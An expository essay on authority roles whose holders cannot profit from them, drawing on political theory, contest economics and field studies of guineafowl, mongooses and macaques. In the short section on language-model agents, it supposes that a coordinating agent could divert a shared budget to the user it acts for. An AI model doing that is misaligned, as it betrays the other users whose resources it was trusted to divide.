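# Authority roles whose holders cannot divert resources to themselves

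## What it means for authority to carry no private benefit

An authority role is a position whose holder makes decisions that bind the other members of a group. The holder can be a judge, the treasurer of a club, an animal, or a computer program that hands out work and money to other programs.

*The evolutionary anthropology of political leadership* (Garfield, von Rueden and Hagen, 2019), a review that covers human societies and other animals, defines political leaders by their outsized influence over community decisions. It adds that leaders often get special rewards in return, so people compete to become leaders and to remain in the role. The review also distinguishes leadership from rank. A high-ranking individual enjoys deference and better access to contested resources, but may have no say in what the group does. Others have a say in what the group does but no better access to its resources.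 People have argued since antiquity about whether holding authority on those terms leads to better decisions, and whether it stops others from fighting over the post.

### Four ways a role can pay its holder

A private benefit is anything the holder gains from the role that the other members do not share. It can be diversion, in which the holder uses the role's powers to move group resources to herself; a side payment, which is a bribe from a member who wants a favourable decision; or office rent, which is the salary, rank and privileges that come with the role. A holder who belongs to the group also gets an ordinary member's share in its success. That share is not a private benefit, since every other member gets one too, but without the three private benefits it may be the holder's only material reason to decide well.

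The case of one charity treasurer shows how separate these routes are. *Protecting charities’ funds* (2016), a fraud review by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, describes a treasurer who diverted funds by misappropriating about £15,000, partly through unauthorised payments to family members. The Commission's remedy was to split financial duties and have another trustee monitor the transactions. Its guidance, *Internal financial controls for charities* (2024), asks every charity to have one person make a payment and a different person authorise it.

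Suppose a village sports club adopts that rule. The treasurer can no longer quietly pay her relatives. But a member who owns a roofing firm can still offer her a holiday if she recommends his quote, and the second trustee will then approve an invoice that looks proper. To address this, the guidance calls for a policy that limits gifts and hospitality and requires a record of them. Neither control covers her pay, so a third rule stops anyone from setting their own. Under all three rules, the club may still choose to pay her well, and people in the village may value her title. Even if the club pays her nothing and nobody cares about the title, she still plays on its pitch like any other member and gains a little when it spends its money sensibly.

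Criminal law makes some of the same distinctions. The United Nations Convention against Corruption has separate articles on embezzlement and bribery in private organisations. Its article on public officials covers diversion for someone else's benefit as well as the official's own. It is sensible to treat payments to a treasurer's family the same way.

### Two claims and a rival

On 2 June 1787 Benjamin Franklin asked the convention drafting the United States Constitution to pay the executive's necessary expenses but no salary. James Madison copied the speech into *Saturday, June 2*, the day's entry in his notes of the debates. Franklin argued that love of power and love of money are each strong motives, and that they become violent when one object satisfies both. If a post of honour is also a place of profit, he said, men with both motives will "move heaven and earth to obtain it". He blamed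 the factions of British politics on the number of such posts. He also thought the struggle for them would be won by "the bold and the violent" instead of the wise and moderate.

That speech conflates the claim that a holder who cannot profit from the role decides better with the claim that nobody fights over a role that pays nothing. Either claim can be true without the other, since a role might attract no rivals and still be done badly, or attract many and be done well.

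Franklin's case for better decisions depends on who volunteers. Another argument for the same conclusion is that even an average holder has no financial motive to distort a decision if every possible decision pays her the same. The two arguments need different evidence, because an experiment that assigns the role at random can measure how temptation affects a holder but not who would have volunteered.

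Franklin cited the high sheriff of an English county, an office that cost its holder money and was therefore "not sought for", yet was well executed. He also cited the Quaker committees that settled members' disputes without pay, and the general who had led the American army for eight years without a salary. He chose these examples because they were successes, and by his own account the sheriffs were usually among the principal gentlemen of the county. Aristotle, in *Politics*, had treated giving office to the wealthy as the whole point of leaving it unpaid. He argued that if posts bring no profit, the poor will prefer to mind their own affairs and the rich, who don't need public money, will take the posts. On that account, removing the pay selects for wealth, but this doesn't settle whether the wealthy decide better. Aristotle also didn't trust unpaid magistrates to leave public money alone,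 and wanted it handed over in front of the whole city, with copies of the accounts lodged in the city's several divisions.

The rival claim is that unpaid office-holders have no reason to work or stay honest. On honesty, Jeremy Bentham argued in *The Rationale of Reward* that officials who handle money need enough pay to keep them from want. A salary then works as a "moral antiseptic", because the fear of losing it outweighs ordinary temptations. His example is the customs officers of Frederick II of Prussia, whose wages did not cover shoes and stockings and who lived by conniving with smugglers. The king raised their pay by half, and his revenue rose by a third. This is a single case with no comparison group, and the officers began below subsistence, so it supports paying people enough to live on but not paying them handsomely. Bentham himself called anything beyond a sufficient salary waste.

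Bentham argued in *The Rationale of Reward* that a salary does not reward effort. A judge on £4,000 a year receives the same sum whether he hears many cases or few, so the salary rewards him only for accepting the post and avoiding dismissal. Bentham thought the judge worked for the pleasure of power, the fear of shame and the hope of fame. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith proposed paying judges only once a case is over, in proportion to the hours each has worked, though hourly fees also reward slow hearings. Economists have since built a fuller case for paying supervisors out of the proceeds of what they supervise.

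Franklin and Bentham disagree mainly about office rent, the value of a post beyond what its holder could get elsewhere. A holder fears dismissal only if the post is worth keeping, so a high salary discourages bribe-taking. But it also attracts rivals who want the post for the money.

### What rivals spend to win a role

Economists usually model such struggles with a contest that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, sets out the simplest form. There are n equal rivals for a prize worth V. Each rival spends some amount e, which nobody refunds, and wins with a probability equal to e divided by E, the spending of all rivals together. It works like a raffle in which money buys tickets. A rival's expected gain is therefore

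V × e/E − e.

One more unit of spending raises the chance of winning by (E − e)/E². A rival goes on spending until that extra chance, multiplied by V, is worth exactly the unit it costs. Since the rivals are alike, E equals n × e, and the condition gives

- spending by each rival: V(n − 1)/n²
- spending by all rivals together: V(n − 1)/n

When five rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 16 and the total is 80. For a prize of 5, each spends 0.8 and the total is 4. If the spending produces nothing useful, as Tullock assumed, the group wastes 80 deciding who gets the 100.

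Contestants together spend four-fifths of the prize's value in both cases. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) confirms that in the classic Tullock contest the ratio of spending to prize does not depend on the size of the prize, so a smaller prize reduces spending only in absolute terms. That result assumes that each unit of effort costs the same as the last. In the paper's own model, where effort gets steadily more expensive and a fixed share of a large number of contestants wins, the ratio rises in proportion to the prize, so halving the prize cuts the total cost to a quarter.

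For an authority role, V is the sum of whatever the winner could divert, the side payments she could collect and the office rent. An ordinary member's share in the group's success is excluded, because the losers get it too. That share gives the holder some reason to decide well without giving anyone a reason to fight for the post. The incentive is weak, since a treasurer who saves a club of a hundred members £1,000 is only £10 better off herself.

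Real people spend more than the formula predicts. Of the 30 experiments that Sheremeta reviews, 28 found significant overspending, and the median excess was 72%. At that rate, the five rivals for a prize of 100 would spend about 138 between them. The excess also grows with the number of rivals. In one of the experiments, it was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine.

Taking the money out of a role seldom brings V to zero. In another experiment, subjects played thirty rounds for a prize of 120, then one more for a prize of zero, knowing they would have to pay whatever they bid. More than 40% still bid. Sheremeta interprets this as a desire to win for its own sake. But his review also finds that subjects who make mistakes account for part of the overspending, so some of these bids may come from confusion, and that figure is better treated as an upper limit on the share of people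 who value winning itself.

Status also has a monetary value, and Franklin's speech contains an estimate of it. Seats on the French law courts were for sale, and their fees came to no more than 3% of the purchase price a year, when the same money lent at legal interest would have earned 5%. The buyers were giving up at least 2% a year for the honour of judging. Franklin told the story to show that good men will serve at a loss, but it shows equally well that people will bid for a post that loses them money.

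Making decisions can also be a private benefit. A club member who badly wants its money spent on tennis courts rather than the cricket pitch has reason to want the treasurer's job even if it is unpaid. In *The Rationale of Reward*, Bentham listed power among the natural rewards of public office, along with honour and the means of serving one's connections. Some people also seem to value deciding for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that a large majority of their experimental subjects valued the right to decide beyond anything it would earn them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), a later study in France and Japan, also found that people valued control, but traced this to a desire for self-reliance and found that desire for power over others was not a significant motive. If that holds generally, people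 may care less for a role that governs only other people's affairs than for one that governs their own.

The prize of 5 in the example can represent this remainder. Making a role unpaid shrinks the contest for it by an amount that depends on how much of V was money.

### Two games that put the claims to the test

Much of the experimental evidence on authority comes from two games. In a public goods game, each player chooses how much to pay into a pool, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. Take five players with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. A player who pays in g tokens, when the whole group pays in G, ends the round with

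20 − g + 1.6 × G/5.

Each token contributed therefore returns 0.32 to every player, including the contributor. If all five contribute everything, the pool of 100 becomes 160 and each player ends with 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But if four contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the pool of 80 becomes 128, each player receives 25.6, and the one who kept their tokens ends with 45.6.

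Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010), in *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, give the general form of the payoffs. Contributing costs a player c and creates a benefit b, which all n members share equally. When x others contribute, a contributor gets (x + 1)b/n − c and a free-rider gets xb/n. Contributing therefore pays only if b/n exceeds c. If b is 1.6 times c, it doesn't pay even in a group of two.

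In a common-pool game, players instead choose how much to take from a shared stock, and what they leave grows back. For example, a lake might hold up to 100 fish, with the remaining fish doubling after each harvest until they reach that limit. Starting with 100 fish, five players can each take 10 per round forever, but if each takes 20, they empty the lake in the first round.

In either game, the experimenter can create an authority role by letting one participant punish free-riders, set quotas or divide the proceeds. The experimenter can then allow or forbid each source of private benefit with a single rule: keeping tokens from the pool, accepting tokens from other players, drawing a wage or receiving an equal share. If players can also bid or campaign for the role, the experimenter can measure how hard they compete for it.

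### Language-model agents

The players can be people or language-model agents. A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text. A language-model agent is such a model set up to act in an environment, usually as one player among several. Software repeatedly describes the situation to the model in words, carries out the choice the model writes, and reports the result. In a public goods game, the agent reads the rules, its balance and the other players' past contributions, then writes how many tokens it will contribute.

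Developers give some of these agents authority over others because a large job needs someone to split it up, allot the budget and check the results. A team of agents can work faster than a person can follow, so developers give the coordinating role to another agent. Researchers also do this because agents that share a pool of resources can free-ride or overharvest, as people do, and a leader who can ration or punish is an old remedy for both.

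Such an agent draws no salary and has no relatives, so private benefit needs a narrower meaning. It is whatever the agent's instructions set as its goal, such as tokens, computing time or a score, and the gain may belong to the person the agent works for. An agent that acts for one user while dividing a budget among several users' agents can divert money to that user, much as the charity's treasurer diverted it to family.

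## Guineafowl groups: dominance over food without control of movement

Vulturine guineafowl are large, mostly ground-living birds of the East African savannah. They live in stable groups with a steep dominance hierarchy, and high-ranking birds can drive others off good food. In *Shared decision-making allows subordinates to lead when dominants monopolize resources*, Papageorgiou and Farine (2020) tested whether rank also gives birds influence over where the group goes next, studying wild groups at the Mpala Research Center in Kenya.

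### Who leads the group away

Papageorgiou and Farine ranked the birds using 2,113 contests in three groups of 15, 22 and 24 adults. They scored winners and losers with the Elo system used in chess, in which beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. Every male outranked every female.

Guineafowl mostly eat scattered seed and grass, which no bird can keep to itself. To see who leads a group away from this food, researchers followed one group on foot for more than 200 hours and recorded 183 departures. They counted a bird as starting a movement if it went more than 20 metres from the centre of a group that had stayed put for over three minutes. The attempt succeeded if the whole group then went the same way. Any adult could succeed, but higher-ranking birds succeeded more often.

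That advantage may come from sex rather than rank. Papageorgiou, Nyaguthii and Farine (2024), in *Compromise or choose*, put GPS trackers on almost all the adults of two groups and analysed 502,253 cases in which one bird moved off and another could follow. Males attracted more followers than females, but rank made no difference among males or among females. When a male and a female set off in different directions, a third bird choosing between them followed the male only about 55% of the time.

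For the 2020 study, the researchers also set out food that a few birds could guard. Each morning they scattered 9 grams of seed per bird inside a circle 1.5 metres across, and recorded 41 visits by seven groups, mostly on video. The whole group arrived and started eating together. After about five minutes the dominant birds began to push others out, and after about eight minutes the last bird left.

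Birds that had lost their place on the seed started 35 of the 41 departures. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 13 birds were standing outside by then, which would be most of a group that size. In the three groups with known ranks, the three highest-ranking males started none of the 33 departures. That is harder to attribute to chance, since three birds drawn at random from groups of 15 to 24 adults would have started about five.

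### Why the dominant birds give up the food

A guineafowl on a fresh food patch pecks about four times a second. After a dominant bird drives it out, its rate falls to 0.06 pecks a second, and some excluded birds try to get back in. An excluded bird has no food to stay for, but it can't safely leave alone. In the Max Planck Society's *Alpha animals must bow to the majority when they abuse their power* (2020), Farine explains that bright plumage makes an isolated bird an easy target for leopards and martial eagles.

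The excluded birds wait at the edge for a little over a minute on average. Once about 13 have gathered, one sets off and the others go with it. That number was about the same in larger and smaller groups. In the only failed attempt, the first bird to lose its place in a session tried to set off while all the others were still feeding.

The dominant birds must now either keep eating or keep up with the group. They leave while there is still food on the ground. Birds on the patch were pecking 3.5 times a second when the departure began, and 2.7 times a second in the last ten seconds before the last bird left. In one group tracked by GPS, the last birds to leave were much further from the others than they were on average that day, and were moving much faster. Papageorgiou and Farine conclude that the dominant birds are drawn away by the departing group rather than steering it from behind.

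The peck rates come from about ten birds at each stage, each watched for five seconds. The dominant birds had also been eating for longest, so they may have left the food more readily because they were full. The groups learned where the seed was laid and visited it first thing every day, so it differed from natural food in more than its layout.

### Taking without deciding

The dominant birds can take the food but do not control when the group leaves it. This is the reverse of an authority role without private benefit, whose holder makes decisions but cannot take the resources. The excluded birds come closer to that description, since they set the group's direction and cannot get at the seed. But they are also the hungriest birds present and gain the most from moving. No bird holds a role, either, because the researchers found no consistency in which bird went first.

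This makes the study poor evidence that decision-makers without a private stake make better decisions. Leaving may well have been the right choice for the average bird. If 13 birds in a group of 20 are outside the patch, the seven on it peck about 25 times a second in total, or 1.2 pecks per group member. The figure was 4 when every bird was eating, so even a mediocre next stop could be an improvement. But the study did not measure what the birds ate there. If leaving was a good decision, it was probably because the birds that made it were the ones going hungry.

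There is only slight evidence that such a role goes uncontested. The birds often fight over food, while Papageorgiou and Farine report no fights over who goes first. This would be expected if going first gets a bird nothing that its followers don't also get. However, they recorded fights in order to rank the birds, and didn't look for struggles over leadership.

Dominant guineafowl can hold a food patch only until the others leave, because the dominant birds need company too. This limit may fail where that need is weaker. Papageorgiou and Farine contrast guineafowl with barnacle geese, among which subordinates find rich patches and dominant birds take them over and monopolise them through the following year.

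### Leaders who gain from fights

Group decisions can go badly wrong when the animals that gain most from them also make them. Political scientists have long argued that autocracies are more warlike than democracies because an autocrat can go to war for private gain. In *The evolution of democratic peace in animal societies*, Hunt, Patel and colleagues (2024) asked whether evolution could produce the same pattern without human institutions.

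The model extends the Hawk-Dove game, a standard way to model animal fights. Two groups meet over a resource worth R, and each plays either Hawk or Dove. Two Doves split the resource, and a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove. Two Hawks fight, and the winner gains R while the other loses L, which is larger than R.

Suppose other groups play Hawk with probability P. Against a Dove, a group that plays Hawk gets R instead of R/2. Against a Hawk, it gets (R − L)/2 on average instead of nothing. The advantage of Hawk over Dove is therefore

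(1 − P) × R/2 + P × (R − L)/2 = (R − P × L)/2.

This is positive as long as P is below R/L, so evolution pushes P up to that level and no further.

Hunt and colleagues then divide each group into leaders and followers, who can receive different shares of the resource (R) and the loss (L). Each class favours a P equal to its share of R divided by its share of L. In their main example, 30% of the group are leaders, and the loss from losing a fight is twice the value of the resource. A leader gets 22% more of the resource than a follower and bears 18% less of the loss. Their equations give the following results.

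| Who decides | Chance that a group plays Hawk | Meetings that end in a fight | Average net gain per group, as a share of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders alone | 66% | 44% | 6% |
| Anyone, if all members share gains and losses equally | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Followers | 44% | 20% | 30% |

Groups that never fought would each average 50% of R, so a fairly small advantage for leaders wipes out most of the possible gain. If leaders gain and lose like everyone else, it makes no difference who decides. This supports the claim that private benefit distorts decisions. The model assigns leadership at random, so the result doesn't depend on assumptions about who volunteers.

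In this game, a ban on diversion would remove only part of the leaders' bias towards fighting. If leaders took an ordinary share of the resource but still bore less of the loss, they would favour Hawk 58% of the time, about halfway between the biased and unbiased figures. Even unbiased leaders, who decide as an average member would, would fight in a quarter of meetings, although every group would do better if none of them fought.

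Giving followers a little influence doesn't make the group more peaceful, because leaders evolve to favour Hawk more strongly and offset it. This continues until each follower has about 22% of a leader's influence. Above that point, leaders already favour Hawk every time and can't offset any more, so the group becomes more peaceful. From about 54% upwards, followers get exactly the outcome they prefer because they outnumber the leaders.

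The result reverses if leaders gain less from fights than followers do, or suffer more in them. Sharing the decision then makes groups more aggressive, which Hunt and colleagues call "democratic war".

Nobody in the model can compete to lead, so it can't test whether a role without private benefit stays uncontested. Hunt and colleagues suggest a version in which individuals give something up for more influence. Their model also requires every member to follow the group's decision. Sankey, Hunt and colleagues (2022), in *Leaders of war*, simulated groups in which a single leader chooses between Hawk and Dove but each member's fighting effort evolves separately. Leaders usually got the larger share of the benefits but did not always exploit the others. Small groups, little migration and frequent encounters favoured leaders who started fights and contributed little to them. The opposite conditions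 favoured "heroic" leaders who fought harder than anyone else. A larger share of the benefits can therefore also compensate a leader for extra effort on the group's behalf.

### Mongoose wars

The main field evidence comes from banded mongooses in Uganda. Johnstone, Cant and colleagues (2020), in *Exploitative leaders incite intergroup warfare in a social mammal*, found that females start fights between groups and mate with males from the rival group during the fighting, while males suffer most of the harm.

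Green, Sankey and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness incentives to male fighters undermine fighting performance in intergroup contests*, describe what female mongooses gain from mating with males outside their group. Most mongooses stay in the group they were born in, so a female's usual mates are often her relatives. Pups with an outside father are heavier and more likely to survive their first year. Fertile females lead the group into a rival's territory and, once the fighting starts, escape the males that guard them. Conflict between groups causes more than 10% of adult deaths of known cause, a level that few social mammals reach.

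Across 261 contests, Green and colleagues found that winning groups lost more paternity to their rivals than losing groups did. They suggest that some of the rival males were mating instead of fighting. If so, private incentives distort the behaviour of ordinary fighters as well as leaders. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* found that losing groups were more likely to escalate to violence when they had many adult males, regardless of how many their rivals had. The females' motives can explain why the groups meet, but the number of males also affects what happens when they do.

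The mongooses fit the model's prediction for leaders who gain more and risk less, but this doesn't show that sharing the decision would make them more peaceful. Testing that would require comparing groups or species that share decisions about fighting to different degrees, and Hunt and colleagues point out that most research on animal decisions has covered movement and foraging. As the guineafowl illustrate, animals that control one kind of decision may not control another.

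### What leaders gain in other mammals

In most mammals, leaders seem to gain much less than female mongooses do. In *Leadership in Mammalian Societies*, Smith, Gavrilets and colleagues (2016) compared eight wild species, including elephants, lions and spotted hyenas, with eight small-scale human societies. They rated leaders' payoffs separately for group movement, food acquisition, conflict within the group and dealings with other groups. On their five-point scale, 1 means that leaders lose a lot by leading, 3 that leaders and followers do equally well, and 5 that leaders take far more than followers.

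The supplement, *Leadership in Mammalian and Small-Scale Human Societies* (2016), lists 60 such ratings. Leaders did about as well as followers in 28 of them, moderately better in 17, much better in 9 and worse in 6. Leaders therefore often gain little or nothing extra, even without a rule that forbids them to profit.

These ratings are expert judgements, and Smith and colleagues say that biologists have little systematic knowledge of how leading benefits or harms the leader. A high rating also can't show whether an animal gains because it leads or because it outranks the others. Researchers could separate these effects in guineafowl only because they measured rank and leadership independently.

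Smith and colleagues also found that powerful leaders tend to benefit most. The nine highest payoff ratings all concern conflict within or between groups. Payoffs did not differ significantly between the four areas, but power did. Leaders had the most power in conflicts, including the kind of fights that dominant monkeys break up.

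## Pigtailed macaques that break up other animals' fights

Pigtailed macaques are monkeys from Southeast Asia that live in groups of several adult males and many females. In captivity, a few powerful animals regularly stop fights between other group members. These animals have an authority role, although nobody appointed them, because their decisions bind the others. Dominant guineafowl, by contrast, control food but not where the group goes.

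Most of the evidence comes from one group of 84 macaques at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia. The biologist Jessica Flack observed the group from June to October 1998. There are no detailed data on how wild pigtailed macaques intervene in fights.

### Stepping in without taking a side

In *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species*, Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005) distinguished two kinds of intervention among the group's 48 adults and subadults. In impartial intervention, which they call policing, the intervener treats both combatants alike. It may only approach to within 3 to 5 metres, stand midway between them, or threaten both at once. In partial intervention, it attacks only one combatant or is friendly to only one. They recorded 1,135 partial interventions and 447 impartial ones.

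Taking sides in a fight is easy to explain, since it can protect a relative or weaken a rival. An impartial intervener also risks a bite, but the whole group shares the benefit of being calmer. Policing differs from punishment because it doesn't single out the animal that did wrong. *Human and nonhuman norms* notes that researchers have failed to get chimpanzees in the laboratory to punish a thief for stealing another's food, although there are reports of chimpanzees policing fights.

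### Power as agreement among subordinates

When a pigtailed macaque has learned that it will probably lose to another, it silently bares its teeth at that animal, even when they have nothing to fight about. Within a pair, the same animal nearly always gives the signal. Flack and colleagues recorded 1,218 of these signals, counting only those given in peaceful situations by animals that were not also crouching, fleeing or screaming.

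They then calculated each animal's power as

T × H, where H = −Σ r log r.

T is the number of signals the animal received, and r is the share of them that came from each sender. H is zero if all the signals came from one sender, and it rises as they are spread more evenly across more senders. With natural logarithms, the power of a monkey that receives 40 signals from one subordinate is 0. Its power is 55 if four subordinates each give it ten signals, and 148 if forty subordinates each give it one. A high score therefore requires many group members to agree that the animal is stronger than they are.

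The monkeys collectively build up the distribution of power in their groups as they learn about one another and signal what they have learned. According to *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, this distribution does not map directly onto body size or even fighting ability.

In the Yerkes group, most animals had similar scores and a few had far higher ones. The average score was 81, and the alpha male's was 1,101.

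### Who policed, and at what cost

Flack and colleagues counted an intervention as effective if the fight stopped or became less intense within five seconds. By that standard, 189 of the 447 impartial interventions worked. The alpha, beta and delta males and the alpha female made 138 of them, or 34.5 each, and one animal made 85. That leaves 51 for the other 44 animals, or about one each. (The paper's own figure for the others is 5.8 each, which would add up to more than the total.)

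Some of these fights would have ended anyway, since half of all fights lasted 15 seconds or less. Flack and colleagues required the combatants to be looking at the intervener or reacting to it, but they had no matched set of fights without an intervention to compare with.

Other monkeys responded aggressively to 8% of impartial interventions and 14% of partial ones. Impartial interventions were safer overall because the most powerful animals made so many of them, not because impartiality protects the intervener. Averaged over individual monkeys, the rate was 15% for both kinds.

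Among the 12 animals with above-average power, the more powerful ones stopped more fights and met less retaliation than their number of interventions would predict. They did not achieve this by choosing easier fights. However, the alpha male strongly influenced these results, and power predicted little among the remaining animals.

Family ties don't explain the policing. Family size accounted for little of the variation in how often an animal policed, while power accounted for almost half. The four main policers were unrelated to the combatants in 98.5% of their interventions.

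### Removing three males for a day

In *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005) tested what these animals did for the group by temporarily removing three of them. About once every two weeks for 20 weeks, on randomly chosen days, the researchers confined the alpha, beta and delta males to the indoor housing for ten hours. The males could still see and hear the others but had little physical contact with them. Observation started two hours after the removal, to let any stress from the procedure subside, and lasted eight hours. The researchers compared the resulting 78 hours of data with 156 hours from days when nobody interfered with the group.

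The fourth adult male stayed in the group. So did the alpha female, because removing her might have disrupted the hierarchy among the females.

The trouble during the absence of three top males does not seem to have come simply from a struggle for their ranks. In such a struggle, more animals should have fought back when attacked, and subordinates should have started more fights with dominant animals. The share of aggression that met with aggression in return barely changed, from 28% to 29%, and subordinates started fewer fights with dominant animals.

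Losing any group member might also be disruptive. Near the end of the study, vets permanently removed a low-ranking female who was ill, and her absence did not have the same effects. This is a weak control, because one sick female differs from three large males in much more than policing. Heat is unlikely to explain the effects, because removal days averaged less than two degrees Fahrenheit warmer.

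Flack and colleagues compared the same 45 adults and subadults on both kinds of day, and used stricter significance thresholds because they tested 32 measures. These are the main results:

| Average for the remaining animals | Males present | Males removed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of one-on-one aggression | 0.13 | 0.17 | No |
| Rate of aggression by interveners | 0.08 | 0.13 | Yes |
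| Rate of joining another animal's intervention | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Intensity of interveners' aggression (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.13 | 3.57 | Yes |
| Share of conflicts followed by reconciliation | 25% | 17% | Yes |
| Rate of grooming received | 0.06 | 0.05 | Yes |

The remaining monkeys also bit more and played less. No other animal took over the policing.

Flack and colleagues conclude that the males prevent fights from starting as well as stopping them. The raw counts give this only weak support. There were 1,111 conflicts in the 156 normal hours and 570 in the 78 removal hours, or 7.1 and 7.3 an hour. The normal total includes the three males' own conflicts, so the increase among the other animals may have been larger. The fights themselves changed more clearly. With the males removed, more animals joined in, they attacked harder, and fewer opponents made up afterwards.

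The removals also changed who spent time with whom. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack, Girvan and colleagues (2006) mapped networks of grooming, play, sitting in contact and sitting within arm's reach. Any network shrinks when three members leave, so they deleted the males from the data for normal days and compared the resulting networks with those observed when the males were gone.

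The remaining monkeys had fewer grooming and play partners on removal days than the reduced network predicted. The number of contact-sitting partners did not change significantly. Animals that sat near the same monkey were more likely to sit near each other, which suggests the group was splitting into cliques, but this increase appeared in only one of the four networks.

Fewer than 20% of fights were effectively interrupted, so the males' presence may matter more than their interventions. Monkeys may mix more freely when they expect someone to stop a fight from spreading. But the experiment removed the males as well as their policing, and the males could have calmed the group in other ways. Flack and colleagues found that the males didn't receive an unusual amount of grooming or link otherwise separate parts of the group, which makes some alternatives less likely. Ruling them out would require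 an experiment that left the males in place but prevented them from intervening.

### Why nobody challenged the interveners

Combatants rarely resisted these males because they already expected to lose to them. If one combatant thinks it can beat the intervener, the intervention adds another fight. To stop a brawl, the intervener therefore needs every participant to recognise its strength.

Flack and colleagues built this into a simple model. An intervener stops a fight with probability

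1 − e^(−r × D),

where D is the gap in power between the intervener and the stronger combatant, and r sets how much small gaps matter. An intervener that is only as powerful as the stronger combatant never succeeds. If r is 1, a gap of 1 gives a 63% chance of success and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

In their model, Flack and colleagues also assume that unequal opponents fight less often but do more harm when they fight. Conflict then harms the group most when power is moderately unequal. It does less harm only when a few animals are far more powerful than the rest, so the researchers expect effective policing only in such groups.

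Rhesus macaques, a related species, provide some support for this. *Social power, conflict policing, and the role of subordination signals* (Beisner, Hannibal and colleagues, 2016) found that a few animals held most of the power in seven captive groups, and that more powerful animals policed more. Earlier evidence for the link came only from the Yerkes group. The same measure of power won't work for every macaque species, since *Social Tolerance in Wild Female Crested Macaques (Macaca nigra)* found that baring the teeth was not a signal of submission in the females it covered.

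Agreement about who is strong explains why interventions met little resistance, but not whether others compete for the rank that makes intervening possible. Observations of the Yerkes group can't show this, because its managers removed young males at puberty and replaced the adult males about every four years, which took out many of the likely challengers. *Social stability via management of natal males in captive rhesus macaques* (Pritchard, Beisner and Nathman, 2024) describes captive males trying to rise in the groups they were born in, which they can't leave as they would in the wild. These attempts can destabilise the groups. *Alpha Male Replacements and Delayed Dispersal in Crested Macaques (Macaca nigra)* (Marty, Hodges and colleagues) reports that males often fight fiercely for the top position in species where a few males father most of the young.

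### Whether policing pays

Higham, Heistermann and colleagues, in *Female fertile phase synchrony, and male mating and reproductive skew*, call status the main determinant of reproductive success among male mammals that live in groups, though the link varies widely among primates. The policing males hold high rank, so their role carries a private benefit, something like office rent. They resemble Franklin's unpaid sheriffs, who were already among the principal gentlemen of the county. Whether breaking up a fight brings them anything beyond the benefits of rank is a separate question.

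Flack and colleagues suggest that a policer may gain because future social partners see it as good at resolving conflicts. Any such reward did not come as extra grooming. The males could also benefit from a calm group because they may have fathered up to 23 of its infants and juveniles, though Flack and colleagues had no paternity data. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* counts higher rank among the benefits of impartial intervention and argues that such intervention is therefore not biologically altruistic.

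Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, compared three explanations for policing. If it stabilises the group, powerful animals of both sexes should do it, in all kinds of fights, and mostly when the group is unstable. If it protects a male's rank, he should intervene in fights between other males. If it brings him mates, he should intervene in fights between females, so that they stay in the group.

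Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues draw their main evidence from 11 chimpanzees at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland. The two top males policed 69 of 438 conflicts, ended 60 of them immediately, and faced aggression only once. They intervened in fights between males, between females and between the sexes roughly in proportion to how often each occurred. In two of three other zoos, high-ranking females also policed. The researchers conclude that policing mainly serves to stabilise the group.

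The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits self-interest. At Gossau, the zoo had just introduced three females, and the two males who policed were contesting the top rank. The younger one was first seen policing in May 2007, the same month his rival was first seen submitting to him, and he tended to police fights between males more than other fights. Male rank was also uncertain during the unstable periods at the other zoos, and a male has most to gain from showing authority when rank is uncertain.

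The comparison between stable and unstable periods also uses very few events. At Arnhem, chimpanzees policed ten of 376 conflicts in unstable times and three of 365 in stable times. At Chester, the figures were about seven of 4,000 and none of 256. Even if the underlying rate were the same in both periods, the most likely number in the smaller Chester sample would be zero.

In *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, Beisner and McCowan (2013) tested whether rhesus macaques that intervene in fights gain a mating benefit. Impartial interveners were not significantly more likely to mate with the animals whose fights they had interrupted. But an animal that helped an unrelated subordinate in a one-on-one fight during the mating season was more likely to mate with that subordinate. In this species, at least, taking a side seems more likely to bring a private reward than staying impartial.

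### Taking a side can also keep order

Beisner and McCowan watched seven captive groups for 1,500 hours and recorded 5,045 interventions that took a side and 440 impartial ones. Groups with more successful impartial interventions in fights among three or more animals had fewer wounds. Some kinds of side-taking were also associated with calmer groups. Severe aggression was less common where animals more often successfully helped non-relatives in these larger fights. Staff had to remove fewer animals for social reasons where animals more often helped unrelated subordinates.

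Helping relatives had the opposite association. Groups with more successful support for relatives in one-on-one fights had more severe aggression, and those with more support for dominant relatives had more wounds. This suggests that the intervener's stake in the outcome may matter more than whether it treats both sides alike. A human referee who pulls an attacker off a victim also takes a side, but that doesn't make him corrupt.

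Retaliation was much rarer when the intervener had no relative in the fight. Targets retaliated in 3 of the 440 impartial interventions, but in 253 of the 556 cases in which an animal helped a subordinate relative in a one-on-one fight. Part of the difference is probably because animals that support a relative often take on a dominant opponent. But for the lowest-ranking monkeys, which the others do not fear, intervening impartially was riskier than helping a relative.

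The links with group order come from only seven data points, and Beisner and McCowan chose the best two-variable models from many candidates, which makes chance patterns easy to find. They also counted successful interventions, and a fight may be easier to stop in a group that is already calm.

### How far one group can go

The Yerkes results have a similar weakness. The statistical tests treat 45 monkeys as separate observations, but the monkeys lived together and fought one another, so a single bad day could affect many of them at once. The removals also took up only about ten days and involved only one group. The results are reasonable evidence that these three males kept that group calmer, but they can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere or whether the group would have adapted to a longer absence.

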